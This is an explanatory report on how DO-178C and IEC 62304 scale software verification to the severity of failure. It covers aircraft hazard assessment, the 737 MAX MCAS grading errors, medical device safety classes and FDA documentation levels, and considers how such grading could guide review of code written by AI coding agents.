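# Scaling Software Checks to the Harm of Failure: DO-178C, IEC 62304 and Code Written by AI Agents

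## Why the two standards scale checking to the harm a failure could do

DO-178C and IEC 62304 are standards for software whose failure can injure or kill people. DO-178C covers software in civil aircraft, and IEC 62304 covers software in medical devices, such as the program that sets how fast an infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein. Both standards grade software by how much harm its failure could do, and the grade determines how thoroughly the developer must check it. DO-178C has five software levels, A to E, and IEC 62304 has three safety classes, A to C.

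Software for a flight control computer typically belongs in Level A because its failure could destroy the aircraft and kill the people aboard (Umer, 2025, *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*). Software that plays seat-back films belongs in Level E, which has no requirements to meet, because nobody is in danger if the films stop.

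Both standards grade a danger without considering how likely the software itself is to fail. This may seem odd, since most people would consider both how bad a danger is and how likely it is, but the standards do it because of the way software fails.

### Wear and mistakes

A hydraulic pump wears out, and its maker can run a few hundred pumps, count the failures and publish a failure rate. An engineer can then use the rates of the parts to work out a rate for the whole system. If one pump fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and a second, independent pump can do the same job, the chance of losing both in a given hour is about 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or one in ten billion. The engineer compares the result with a target, which for large airliners comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A failure that could kill two or more people should have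 an average probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per flight hour or less.

Software does not wear out, so a program in the same state with the same inputs does the same thing on its last day in service as on its first. It usually fails because someone made a mistake during development that had no effect until certain inputs triggered it. The FAA therefore distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, which includes any mistake in requirements, design or implementation.

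A requirement is a statement of what the software must do. The infusion pump's requirements might leave out a maximum dose. Or they might include one, but the design might let another part of the program overwrite it. Or a programmer might write milligrams where the design has micrograms. Age causes none of these mistakes, and a spare copy of the program would not help because it would contain the same mistake.

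Engineers have no agreed way to turn design mistakes into a failure rate. Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing avionics, makes this point about both software and complex electronic hardware in its *Introduction to DO-178C*. So the important distinction is between failures caused by wear and failures caused by design mistakes, which affect some hardware as well as software.

Running a program until its failure rate becomes clear works only for modest targets. John Rushby's *What Is Software Assurance?* puts the practical limit of statistically valid random testing at a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴. Reaching 10⁻⁹ per hour would take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Even a test that long would not be conclusive. Software with a true failure rate of λ per hour runs for t hours without a failure with probability e^(−λt). At a rate of exactly 10⁻⁹, it therefore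 has a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%, of running for a billion hours without a failure, and software somewhat worse than the target could easily pass too.

Testing every possible case fails for a different reason. The FAA notes that engineers may be unable to determine all the states a complex system can be in, and where they can, there may be too many to test. A function with just two 32-bit inputs has 2⁶⁴ input combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second.

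The medical standard starts from the same difficulty. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device manufacturers, quotes the standard's 2006 text as stating that "there is no agreement on how to determine the probability" of software failures by traditional statistics. Under the 2015 text, manufacturers are to take that probability as 1 when they choose a safety class, so they assume the software will fail and consider the consequences.

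The Johner Institute thinks this pessimism can go too far. It argues that tests, field records and published defect counts give at least an order-of-magnitude estimate of the probability of failure, and that a manufacturer who follows the prescribed process for new software and tests nearly all of its code should be able to assume a failure in no more than one use in a hundred. That figure may be useful for weighing the risks of a particular device, but it is a rule of thumb without a derivation, and it is far higher than one in a billion. The institute concedes that published figures do not prove that a given product achieves them.

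### Rigor in place of a number

Without a usable figure for likelihood, the standards rely on severity. The FAA calls the general approach development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation until there is adequate confidence that the system is safe. The worse the possible effect on the aircraft, the more rigorous the work should be. Rigor means how many things the developer must show, how strong the evidence must be, and how independent the person showing them must be.

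Much of this work is verification, which means showing by review, analysis, test or proof that a work product meets its requirements. Suppose a requirement for the infusion pump limits the flow to a stated maximum. One engineer might read the code against that requirement, and another might request twice the maximum from the running pump software and confirm that it refuses. Such verification catches the programmer's slip with the units, but it can overlook the missing dose limit, because code can meet a bad requirement. The requirements therefore need checking too.

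Scaling checks to harm rests on the assumption that doing more of the prescribed work leaves fewer dangerous mistakes in the software. DO-178C does not argue for this at any length. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA project for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) set out to write down the argument that DO-178C contains or implies. That argument and a companion argument about software tools fill most of a report of nearly 200 pages.

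### The two standards and their standing in law

RTCA, an American organisation originally called the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, publishes DO-178C. Its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same text as ED-12C. The first DO-178 appeared in 1982 and revision A in 1985, and each had three grades. The 1982 document called them critical, essential and non-essential, and revision A numbered them 1 to 3. Revision B, a complete rewrite that the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) dates to 1 December 1992, introduced the five levels.

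Revision C followed on 13 December 2011, after a joint committee had worked on it for more than six years. Holloway and Graydon recount that the committee was told to stay compatible with revision B except where that would leave the document out of step with current practice. The five levels have therefore been in place since 1992, three decades before coding agents appeared.

The law requires the aircraft to be safe, and regulators accept DO-178C as one way to show that its software is, but neither version of the standard is itself a law. *AMC 20-115D* (2017) sets out the position of EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and an FAA circular matches it closely. The guidance covers software on certified aircraft, engines and propellers, and in separately authorised equipment. An applicant may propose another method, but must show that it ensures an equivalent level of software safety,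 and EASA must approve it for that product. An applicant who chooses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. Each objective is a result that the developer has to demonstrate, and the developer can largely choose how to achieve it.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) prepared IEC 62304 with the International Organization for Standardization and published the first edition in May 2006. It grew out of a 2001 American standard that had no safety classes. The classes were among the main additions, according to the US edition, *Medical device software* (2016), from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI). IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) revised the rules for choosing a class and added requirements for older software already on the market. A second edition may not appear until 2029. It would replace the three classes with two levels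 if it keeps to the draft that NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) describes.

The standard applies whether the software is part of a device or is itself the device, as with a program that calculates a dose. It does not cover the final validation and release of the whole device. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), which combines the first edition with its amendment, requires a manufacturer to carry out all the processes, activities and tasks it assigns to the software's class.

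IEC 62304 also gets its legal force from outside the standard itself. AAMI's standards are voluntary unless a government body adopts them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recognises IEC 62304, and its *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) encourages developers to consider it. In the European Union, a harmonised standard is one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal as a recognised route to meeting the law. The Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the 2015 version of IEC 62304 does not yet have that status, though it counts as the state of the art. Some summaries, including MathWorks' *What Is IEC 62304?*, do call the standard harmonised in the EU.

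### The grades side by side

DO-178C ties each level to a failure condition, which is the effect that one or more failures have on the aircraft and its occupants. *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017) lists the pairs, from catastrophic at Level A to no effect at Level E. The table describes the aircraft harms in the FAA's terms and puts each standard's most serious grade first.

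| Standard | Grade | Worst harm that a failure could do |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Level A | Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft |
| DO-178C | Level B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew |
| DO-178C | Level C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin, much more work for the crew, or physical distress and possibly injuries among passengers |
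| DO-178C | Level D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort |
| DO-178C | Level E | No safety effect: inconvenience at most |
| IEC 62304 | Class C | Death or serious injury |
| IEC 62304 | Class B | Injury that is not serious |
| IEC 62304 | Class A | No injury or damage to health |

DO-178C and IEC 62304 rank severity in opposite alphabetical order. Level A in DO-178C is for software that could bring down an airliner, while Class A in IEC 62304 is for software that cannot hurt anyone. A Level B failure can kill people, but a Class B failure, by definition, cannot. Class C covers everything from a single serious injury to many deaths, a range that DO-178C splits across at least two levels.

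Software can fail by stopping, by doing the wrong thing, or by doing something nobody asked for. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* observes that the last two are often more serious than a plain loss of function. For example, pilots can take over when an autopilot switches itself off with a warning, but they may not have time if it pushes the nose down without one.

### Why reviewers of AI-written code look to these standards

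A coding agent is an AI system that writes, tests and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. It usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a reviewer checks before it is merged into the main code. The reviewer sees which lines the change would add or remove, then approves it, rejects it or asks for revisions.

Reading code closely takes time, and adding agents to a team does not add reviewers. Suppose five engineers can each read eight changes a day carefully, and their agents open two hundred. The engineers can read only forty of those carefully. They could skim all two hundred, pick forty at random, or pick the forty in which a mistake would do the most damage. Most people would choose the last option, which is why grading by consequence is attractive. Aviation and medicine have done something like this for decades.

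The standards' reasoning applies less closely to ordinary software. Aircraft developers learn what a failure could do from a study of the whole aircraft, but the team behind a website or payroll system has seldom made a similar study. The statistical argument is also weaker there, because a business may be able to tolerate one bad change in a thousand, a rate well within the range that Rushby considers measurable. Such a team could count how often its agents' changes go wrong, and consider likelihood as well as consequence when deciding which changes to read. The argument still holds for rare and very damaging mistakes, such as a change that wipes the customer records, because a team will not see enough of them to estimate how often they happen.

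This report covers software written by AI, including the ordinary code an agent may write around a neural network. Whether the network itself is safe to use in a product, for example to look for tumours in a scan or pick out a runway from a camera image, is a separate question. A person can read an agent's source code, test it and compare it with its requirements like any other code, and it stays the same once it is in the product. A neural network's behaviour comes from numbers set in training, which nobody can check line by line against a list of requirements.

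## Finding the worst effect of a failure and setting the level for aircraft software

Engineers set the level of aircraft software by studying the aircraft, and they begin before most of the software exists. In a functional hazard assessment, they list what the aircraft has to do, work out what would happen if each function failed, and grade each failure condition by its severity. They then apply that grade to the systems, and finally the software, that could cause the failure condition.

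The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B) explains how a manufacturer can use such a study to meet the US safety rule for airliner systems. For detailed methods, the FAA refers manufacturers to two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body. ARP4754 covers the development of an aircraft and its systems, including how levels are assigned, and ARP4761 covers the safety analyses. The current revisions are ARP4754B and ARP4761A. A manufacturer may propose other methods.

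### From a function to a grade

The team starts with functions because it can grade them before anyone has chosen the equipment. For example, slowing down on the runway is one of the aircraft's functions, whatever mix of wheel brakes and reverse thrust the designers choose.

For each function, the team asks how it could stop working or work incorrectly. Brakes, for example, might not respond when the pilot presses the pedals, might respond on one side only, or might come on by themselves during take-off, with or without a warning to the crew. The team also considers the phase of flight and the weather, because a brake failure is harmless at cruising altitude but dangerous on a short, wet runway.

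The team then traces the failure's effects on the aircraft, the flight crew and everyone else, including mechanics and ground staff. The FAA expects the team to consider anything that would make the effects worse, such as smoke in the cockpit. The team may also consider what would reduce them, such as a second system that does the same job, or pilots who notice the problem and respond to it.

The worst effect determines the category. The table gives the FAA's five categories and the average probability it permits for each.

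| Failure condition | Aircraft | Flight crew | Other people | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Death or incapacity | Two or more deaths | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin or capability | Too distressed or overloaded to work reliably | Serious or fatal injury to a few | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
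| Major | Significant loss of safety margin or capability | Discomfort, or much more work | Distress, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or capability | Slightly more work | Discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, for reference only |
| No safety effect | None | None | Inconvenience | No limit |

Any failure condition that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely normally counts as catastrophic.

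The FAA calls identifying and grading failure conditions "necessarily qualitative", and it wants experienced engineers to do this work, with early agreement from the regulator. If the effects are complicated, the team may need a simulator or a flight test to confirm a grade.

Studying functions one at a time can also miss dangerous combinations of failures. The FAA warns that several failure conditions, each only minor or major, may be hazardous or catastrophic together. For example, a faulty sensor that feeds several systems could disturb all of them at once. The team therefore repeats the assessment for each system and updates it as the design develops.

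Two further methods help the team find the causes. A failure modes and effects analysis starts from a part and works up to the effects of its failure. A fault tree starts from the failure condition and works down to the combinations of events that could cause it. The FAA expects a detailed analysis, usually with numbers, for nearly every hazardous or catastrophic failure condition. It often accepts much less for a major one, such as engineering judgement and the service record of similar equipment.

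### What the probabilities apply to

Each probability in the table is an average over all the hours that every aircraft of a type will fly. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours, for a total of 60 million hours. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, a major failure condition would occur about 600 times, or less than once per aircraft. At 10⁻⁷, a hazardous one would occur about six times in the whole fleet. At 10⁻⁹, a catastrophic one would have about a 6% chance of ever occurring. This is consistent with the FAA's verbal definitions, which say that a catastrophic failure condition is not expected to occur during the life of the fleet. Manufacturers do not have to calculate anything for minor failure conditions.

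The figure of 10⁻⁹ comes from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. It therefore set a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system causes together. It then assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target equally among them, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure rests on rough estimates, but the FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

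A catastrophic failure condition must have a small enough probability and, with narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause one, however unlikely that failure is.

None of these figures is a failure rate for software. The FAA restricts them to causes that are "statistically controllable", such as hardware failures.

Developers deal with software mistakes by meeting the objectives for the software's level instead. Level A means that the developer has met the Level A objectives, not that the software fails at most once in a billion hours.

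### How the software gets its level

A function's worst failure condition determines its level, from A to E. Under ARP4754B, the team then assigns a level to each piece of software and electronic hardware that carries out the function. Software that serves several functions normally takes the most serious of their levels, although designers can sometimes justify a lower one by isolating or duplicating software.

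Finding the worst effect of a failure and setting the software level both happen outside DO-178C. EASA makes the same division, using ARP4754B for aircraft, systems and equipment and separate guidance for software. When Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the argument behind DO-178C, their first observation about its adequacy was that it rests on a separate safety process.

The software team therefore receives its level instead of choosing it. This is sensible, because programmers working on one part of an aircraft cannot see everything its failure might affect. They also have a reason to prefer a lower level, since a higher one means more work for them. They still have to report back to the safety engineers, because design decisions create requirements that did not exist at the first hazard assessment, and some of these may introduce new dangers.

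If the safety engineers grade a failure condition as less severe than it is, the software team can meet every objective for the assigned level and still check the software too little.

### Worked example: the attitude display

Attitude is the aircraft's pitch and roll relative to the horizon. In cloud, pilots cannot see the horizon or reliably feel which way up they are, so they depend on their displays. An airliner typically has a primary attitude display for each pilot and a smaller standby display that both can see. The FAA's guidance on electronic displays, *AC 25-11B* (2014), includes example grades for ways these displays can fail.

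If both primary displays go blank, the pilots notice at once and can fly by the standby display. The FAA grades this failure as major to hazardous, depending on the design of the rest of the cockpit. If the standby display goes blank as well, the pilots have no attitude information, and the failure condition is catastrophic.

A display that shows the wrong attitude can be worse than a blank one because the pilot may believe it. If one primary display is misleading, the grade is hazardous. The other pilot's display and the standby are still correct, so the crew has a good chance of spotting the disagreement, but one pilot may already be steering by the wrong attitude. If both primary displays are misleading, the grade is catastrophic even though the standby still works, because two matching displays would look more trustworthy than a standby that disagrees with them.

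The grade for one misleading primary display also rises to catastrophic if the standby has failed or is wrong. The FAA explains that the crew may then be unable to tell which display is correct. Suppose hardware faults make a primary display misleading with a probability of 10⁻⁷ per hour, just within the limit for a hazardous failure condition. The combination would meet the 10⁻⁹ limit for a catastrophic condition only if the two faults were independent and the standby were failed or wrong no more than 1% of the time.

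Software mistakes do not belong in that calculation. If both primary displays run the same program, one mistake in it could mislead both pilots at once. The worst failure condition is catastrophic, so the program belongs in Level A unless the design has some other protection.

The severity of a display failure depends on both what the display shows and how it fails. For example, the FAA grades misleading heading information on both pilots' displays as only major to hazardous. A program that draws both heading and attitude would still take its level from attitude. The FAA tells manufacturers that these example grades do not replace an assessment of the actual aircraft.

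### How the grading went wrong on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous 737. These engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

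MCAS worked when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. A high reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could make it move the stabilizer and push the nose down. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches that adjust, or trim, the stabilizer, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS would push the nose down again five seconds later.

Boeing graded unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, even if MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as it could. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported this in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), its review of Boeing's analysis after two fatal crashes.

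The grade depended on how the pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would immediately trim away the extra force on the control column, and would follow a memorised procedure if the problem continued. Boeing made these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance at the time.

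Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the simulated stabilizer as MCAS would have done, but it did not simulate the faults that might set MCAS off. In a real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading would also shake the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and trigger alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator had to recognise one problem without these distractions.

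According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigators, Boeing then decided in March 2016 to raise the limit on the stabilizer's movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees at low speeds. Boeing reassessed the hazard and kept the grade at major, reasoning that pilots in the simulator had rated the low-speed case as only minor and that the more serious high-speed case had hardly changed.

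Accounts differ on how much movement Boeing considered. Boeing says in the KNKT report that the simulated MCAS ran to its full limit and beyond before the pilots responded. But the Anchorage Daily News, in *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), cites a finding from the same report that Boeing's engineers considered only three seconds of movement, or up to 0.81 degrees. The newspaper adds that they did not consider repeated activations. At 0.81 degrees in three seconds, the full 2.5 degrees would take about nine seconds. The first automatic movements on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds.

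The first accident was Lion Air flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook, and airspeed and altitude alerts appeared. The aircraft then automatically pitched nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, and all 189 people aboard died.

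On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left sensor rose rapidly to about 59 degrees above the right one. The crew discussed the switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor, as the procedure required, and flight data suggest they used them. By then the aircraft was so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the column. The data also suggest the power was back on shortly before the crash, when another automatic movement pushed the nose down. All 157 people aboard died.

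A different crew had met the same fault on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight and landed safely, but they too went through several nose-down movements before using the cut-out switches. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights did not match Boeing's assumptions.

The low grade also meant that Boeing had to do less to find causes. AirInsight, an aviation analysis firm, lists KNKT's finding that a major failure condition required neither a failure modes and effects analysis nor a fault tree. Either would probably have drawn attention to the dependence on one sensor. If Boeing had graded the failure condition as catastrophic, the principle that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have ruled out the design. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the corrected aircraft, it listed the single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

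More thorough checking of the MCAS code might have made little difference. In the NTSB's account, MCAS received false sensor readings and responded as Boeing had designed it to, by commanding the nose down. Comparing the code with its requirements would not have revealed that the requirements were dangerous. A higher grade would have helped mainly by forcing a closer study of the system around the software.

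The case also shows why grading by severity alone is difficult. Once engineers count on pilots to contain a failure, its grade depends partly on how likely the pilots are to succeed. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so engineers use expert judgement and tests for this part of the grade.

A panel of international regulators concluded that MCAS "was not evaluated as a complete and integrated function" in the documents Boeing submitted, Reuters reported. After a meeting in September 2019, Boeing explained in writing how its aircraft-level and system-level hazard assessments fitted together. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) records that the board of experts reviewing the redesign accepted this explanation.

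The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure before assuming that pilots will respond correctly. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, which is stricter about such assumptions, a manufacturer that relies on the crew to respond should verify that the aircraft gives the warning, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should also consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. The manufacturer may still assume a correct response if the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, but it may not use that assumption as a substitute for sound design.

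## Setting the safety class for medical device software

A medical device manufacturer chooses the safety class of its software after studying the risks of the whole device. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing those risks, covers the study, and IEC 62304 covers how to use the results to choose Class A, B or C. The class depends on what surrounds the software as well as the software itself, so the same program could be Class C in one device and Class A in another with better safeguards.

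### Choosing between the three classes

The current rules come from IEC's 2015 amendment. The manufacturer decides whether, in the worst case, the software could contribute to a hazardous situation, one that exposes people, property or the environment to a source of harm. An infusion pump's software could do so by delivering an overdose. Software that only counts a device's uses for billing probably could not, so it would belong in Class A.

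If the software could contribute, the manufacturer considers the safeguards outside it and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. IEC calls these safeguards external risk control measures, and they can include hardware, an independent software system or health care procedures. The Johner Institute's examples include a motor that physically cannot exceed a certain speed, a second software system on its own hardware that intervenes when the first fails, and a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. If such safeguards make the risk acceptable, the software also belongs in Class A. Class A therefore includes some software that could contribute to an injury if a safeguard also failed.

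If the risk is still unacceptable, the choice between Class B and Class C depends on whether the possible injury is serious. The FDA defines a serious injury as one that threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs medical or surgical treatment to prevent permanent damage. A burn that needs surgery to save the use of a hand would be serious, unlike one that heals by itself in a week.

A manufacturer that wants a lower class may add an external safeguard, or rearrange the system around the software, and then classify the software again. It has to check that the safeguard is in place and works. According to the Johner Institute, this usually requires usability tests if the safeguard is a person. The 737 MAX shows why such tests matter, since Boeing's grade for MCAS assumed that pilots would respond in a way that the accident crews did not.

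Software is in Class C until someone classifies it, according to the Johner Institute, so a manufacturer cannot avoid work by delaying classification.

IEC does not set a limit for acceptable risk. It refers manufacturers to the part of ISO 14971 on management responsibilities, which leaves each company to set its own policy. Two companies could therefore put identical software in different classes even if both followed the procedure correctly.

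The word "unacceptable" is also confusing. The Johner Institute points out that manufacturers generally may not sell a product with unacceptable risks, so on a literal reading no software on the market could belong in Class B or C. The rule makes more sense if it refers to risk at an early stage of the work. The manufacturer considers how bad the risk would be if the software failed with only the safeguards outside the software in place, which determines how carefully it must develop the software.

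### Why manufacturers assume that the software will fail

Manufacturers have no credible failure rate for software, so when they choose a safety class, they assume the software will fail. They still consider how likely that failure is to hurt someone.

Kaestner and Furlong's *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* gives the probability of harm as P₁ × P₂, where P₁ is the probability that a mistake in the software causes a failure and P₂ is the probability that the failure leads to harm. Setting P₁ to 1 makes the probability of harm equal to P₂, which the manufacturer can often estimate from ordinary evidence. For example, engineers can measure how often a hardware safeguard fails, and doctors may know how often a given overdose harms patients.

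Christian Johner of the Johner Institute objects that manufacturers tend to misread the rule because they notice the sentence that sets the probability to 1 and overlook the explanation beside it, which limits the assumption to choosing the class. A manufacturer that applied the assumption to the rest of its risk analysis would have to treat every software failure as certain, however well it had tested the software, and would rate a very rare fault as likely as a daily one.

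The committee revising the standard plans to loosen the rule. Kaestner, who has helped write the standard since 2013, explains that manufacturers would assume the software contains defects, but could rate a failure as less likely if they could justify it. For example, a defect in a pump's software might cause a failure only when a nurse enters a weight above 250 kg. The defect is always present, but the failure would be rare.

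P₁ is hard to estimate because a manufacturer would normally fix a defect it knew about, and it cannot say how rarely an undiscovered one would be triggered. Under the draft, manufacturers are to use the highest probability if they cannot put a figure on P₁, so how much the change matters will depend on what auditors accept as a justification.

### Worked example: an infusion pump

One example is a pump that delivers morphine to adults in hospital. A nurse enters the patient's weight and the prescribed dose, and the software calculates the flow rate. For a 70 kg patient on 20 micrograms per kilogram per hour, the dose is 1.4 mg an hour. If each millilitre contains 1 mg of morphine, the pump should deliver 1.4 ml an hour.

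If a software error misplaces the decimal point, the pump could deliver 14 ml an hour. That is ten times the intended dose of morphine and could stop the patient's breathing. The software belongs in Class C because it can contribute to a hazardous situation, nothing outside it prevents the overdose, and the patient could die.

The manufacturer then adds a flow limiter, a narrow passage in the tubing that limits the flow to 2 ml an hour whatever the software commands. If its medical advisers conclude that 2 mg an hour would not seriously harm any of the pump's intended patients, a serious overdose would now require the limiter to fail as well.

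Suppose the limiter fails in one infusion in 100,000, and half of the resulting overdoses cause death or serious injury. If the software failure is treated as certain, the probability of serious harm is 1 × 1/100,000 × 1/2, or one in 200,000 infusions. A company that accepts a risk of one in 100,000 for this degree of harm would consider the overdose controlled, but a company with a limit of one in a million would have to keep the software in Class C or find a better limiter.

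Even a perfect limiter prevents only too high a flow. The software could still calculate too low a flow and leave the patient in pain. If the manufacturer considers that risk unacceptable but the injury not serious, the software belongs in Class B. If it considers the risk acceptable, the software belongs in Class A. Software for a pump that delivers a drug to maintain blood pressure would stay in Class C even with the limiter, because too little of the drug could kill the patient.

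The limiter also has to suit every patient. A 10 kg child on the same dose per kilogram needs only 0.2 ml an hour, so a limit of 2 ml an hour would still allow ten times the intended dose. To sell the pump for children as well, the manufacturer would have to reconsider the safety class.

Suppose the manufacturer wanted to save the cost of the limiter by adding a second routine to the pump's software, which would recalculate the dose and stop the pump if the two answers differed. The Johner Institute accepts that such a check can reduce risk, but it does not lower the class, because the safeguard has to be outside the software system. This is reasonable, since both routines might rely on the same mistaken requirement or read the same corrupted weight from memory, and a crash could stop both. A second, independent software system on its own hardware could count as an outside safeguard, though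 it would need its own safety class. Manufacturers can also give different classes to parts of one system if they separate the parts well enough, but the whole system still takes the highest class among them.

### The FDA's two documentation levels

Since 2023, the FDA has had two grades of its own for device software, which determine how much documentation a manufacturer should submit when it seeks permission to sell the device. Enhanced Documentation is for devices in which a software failure or flaw could present a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury, and Basic Documentation is for the rest. The FDA uses "probable" only to exclude purely hypothetical risks. In the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2023), a webinar for manufacturers, officials put a forehead thermometer in Basic and a hospital ventilator in Enhanced.

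Under the FDA's guidance, unlike IEC 62304, manufacturers must judge the risk before they count any risk controls. The morphine pump would therefore need Enhanced Documentation with or without the flow limiter, while its IEC class might fall from C to B or A. Manufacturers must also consider foreseeable misuse and weak cybersecurity. The FDA recommends Enhanced Documentation for certain blood-bank devices in every case. It also generally recommends it for its highest-risk class of devices and for products that combine a device with a drug, unless the manufacturer can explain why Basic Documentation is enough.

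A Basic grade reduces the documentation a manufacturer submits more than the work it has to do. For example, the FDA does not ask for the detailed software design in a Basic submission, but recommends that the manufacturer keep it on file. The Johner Institute concludes that arguing over whether software is Class B or C makes little sense for a company that also sells in the United States.

### The draft second edition

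The draft second edition has two "software process rigor levels". Level I corresponds roughly to Class A, and Level II to Classes B and C together. According to Kaestner and Furlong, software qualifies for Level I if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. External safeguards would still count in this assessment. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) adds that the committee's design specification, the short document guiding the revision, puts any software that implements a risk control in Level II. If that rule survives, a separate software monitor could lower the level of the program it watches, but the monitor would need Level II.

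Mannion (2025) writes in *IEC 62304 Edition 2* that the two levels align the standard with the FDA. Kaestner denies that the committee is following any particular regulator, and the two schemes do set the boundary between levels in different places. Officials at the FDA's webinar expected many devices in the middle level of its old three-level scheme to move down to Basic, while the IEC draft would move Class B software up. The table shows the grade for each degree of harm, leaving out likelihood.

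| Worst harm if the software fails | IEC 62304 (2015) | IEC draft second edition | FDA (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Class A | Level I | Basic |
| Injury that is not serious | Class B | Level II | Basic |
| Death or serious injury | Class C | Level II | Enhanced |
| *Do outside safeguards count?* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *No* |

The change could be expensive for manufacturers with Class B software. Mannion expects them to need "significant remediation" to bring their documentation up to the higher level, and advises them to start working to the Class C requirements now.

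They probably have some time. The committee received just under 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft, and the Johner Institute reported in July 2026 that the committee would issue a second committee draft next. The institute does not expect a final draft before 2028 and thinks publication may be delayed until 2029, while IEC forecasts October 2028.

Some companies have announced much earlier dates. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* gave 12 August 2026 as the publication date and said the final-draft stage had begun in May. A later page from Critical Software moved publication to early or mid 2027 but still called the text stable. However, ISS's *IEC 62304 ED2*, the Serbian standards body's copy of the IEC project record, lists the project as still at the committee-draft stage, with a date of 29 May 2026 for a committee draft. A draft for voting has to come between that stage and the final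 draft. Mannion reported August 2026 as the target in March 2025, so the company may have repeated an old schedule.

The committee also failed to get a draft of the second edition approved in 2018. A later attempt, IEC's *Health software* (2021), which already used the name "software process rigor level", got no further. In Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2*, Kaestner blames the earlier failure on a lack of consensus and acknowledges that some national committees dislike the present design specification, though a majority accepted it.

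### Whether three classes are too many

The merger of B and C might suggest that people cannot reliably tell three grades apart, and there is some support for this. Kaestner recalls that the 2015 amendment was partly meant to help manufacturers who kept ending up in Class C, and considers it debatable whether it worked. Companies that commented on the FDA's draft guidance also wanted more help in applying the FDA's own grades, and the agency increased the number of worked examples from 5 to 27.

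But these reports describe experience and do not measure how often different people would put the same device in the same class. A grade can also be useless because it makes too little difference to the work. This is the Johner Institute's main complaint about Class B. It argues that any professional developer should do the work that Class B lets a manufacturer skip, such as detailed design, and that debating the class sometimes takes longer than the lower class would save. It recommends working to Class C throughout. The institute is a consultancy that advises manufacturers on compliance, and it may be more comfortable with that recommendation than a small company paying for the work.

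Some German experts want to keep the distinction between the old Classes B and C. The Johner Institute reports that the German standards committee has discussed letting manufacturers describe similar classes within Level II in their own development plans. The design specification seems to leave room for this, since it says the rigor of the methods should match the product. For design reviews, it gives a range from two programmers working together to a formal review. Companies would still distinguish between less and more dangerous software, but the standard would no longer define the boundary.

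Even with only two levels, the boundary between them is not easy to apply. Kaestner reports that the committee is putting much of its effort into explaining "worst case", "unlikely" and "negligible harm". The position of the boundary also affects the consequences of a mistake. A manufacturer that mistook a serious injury for a minor one would still do the Level II work under the IEC draft, but under the FDA's scheme the same mistake would move the device from Enhanced to Basic.

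## Lowering the level by isolating or duplicating software

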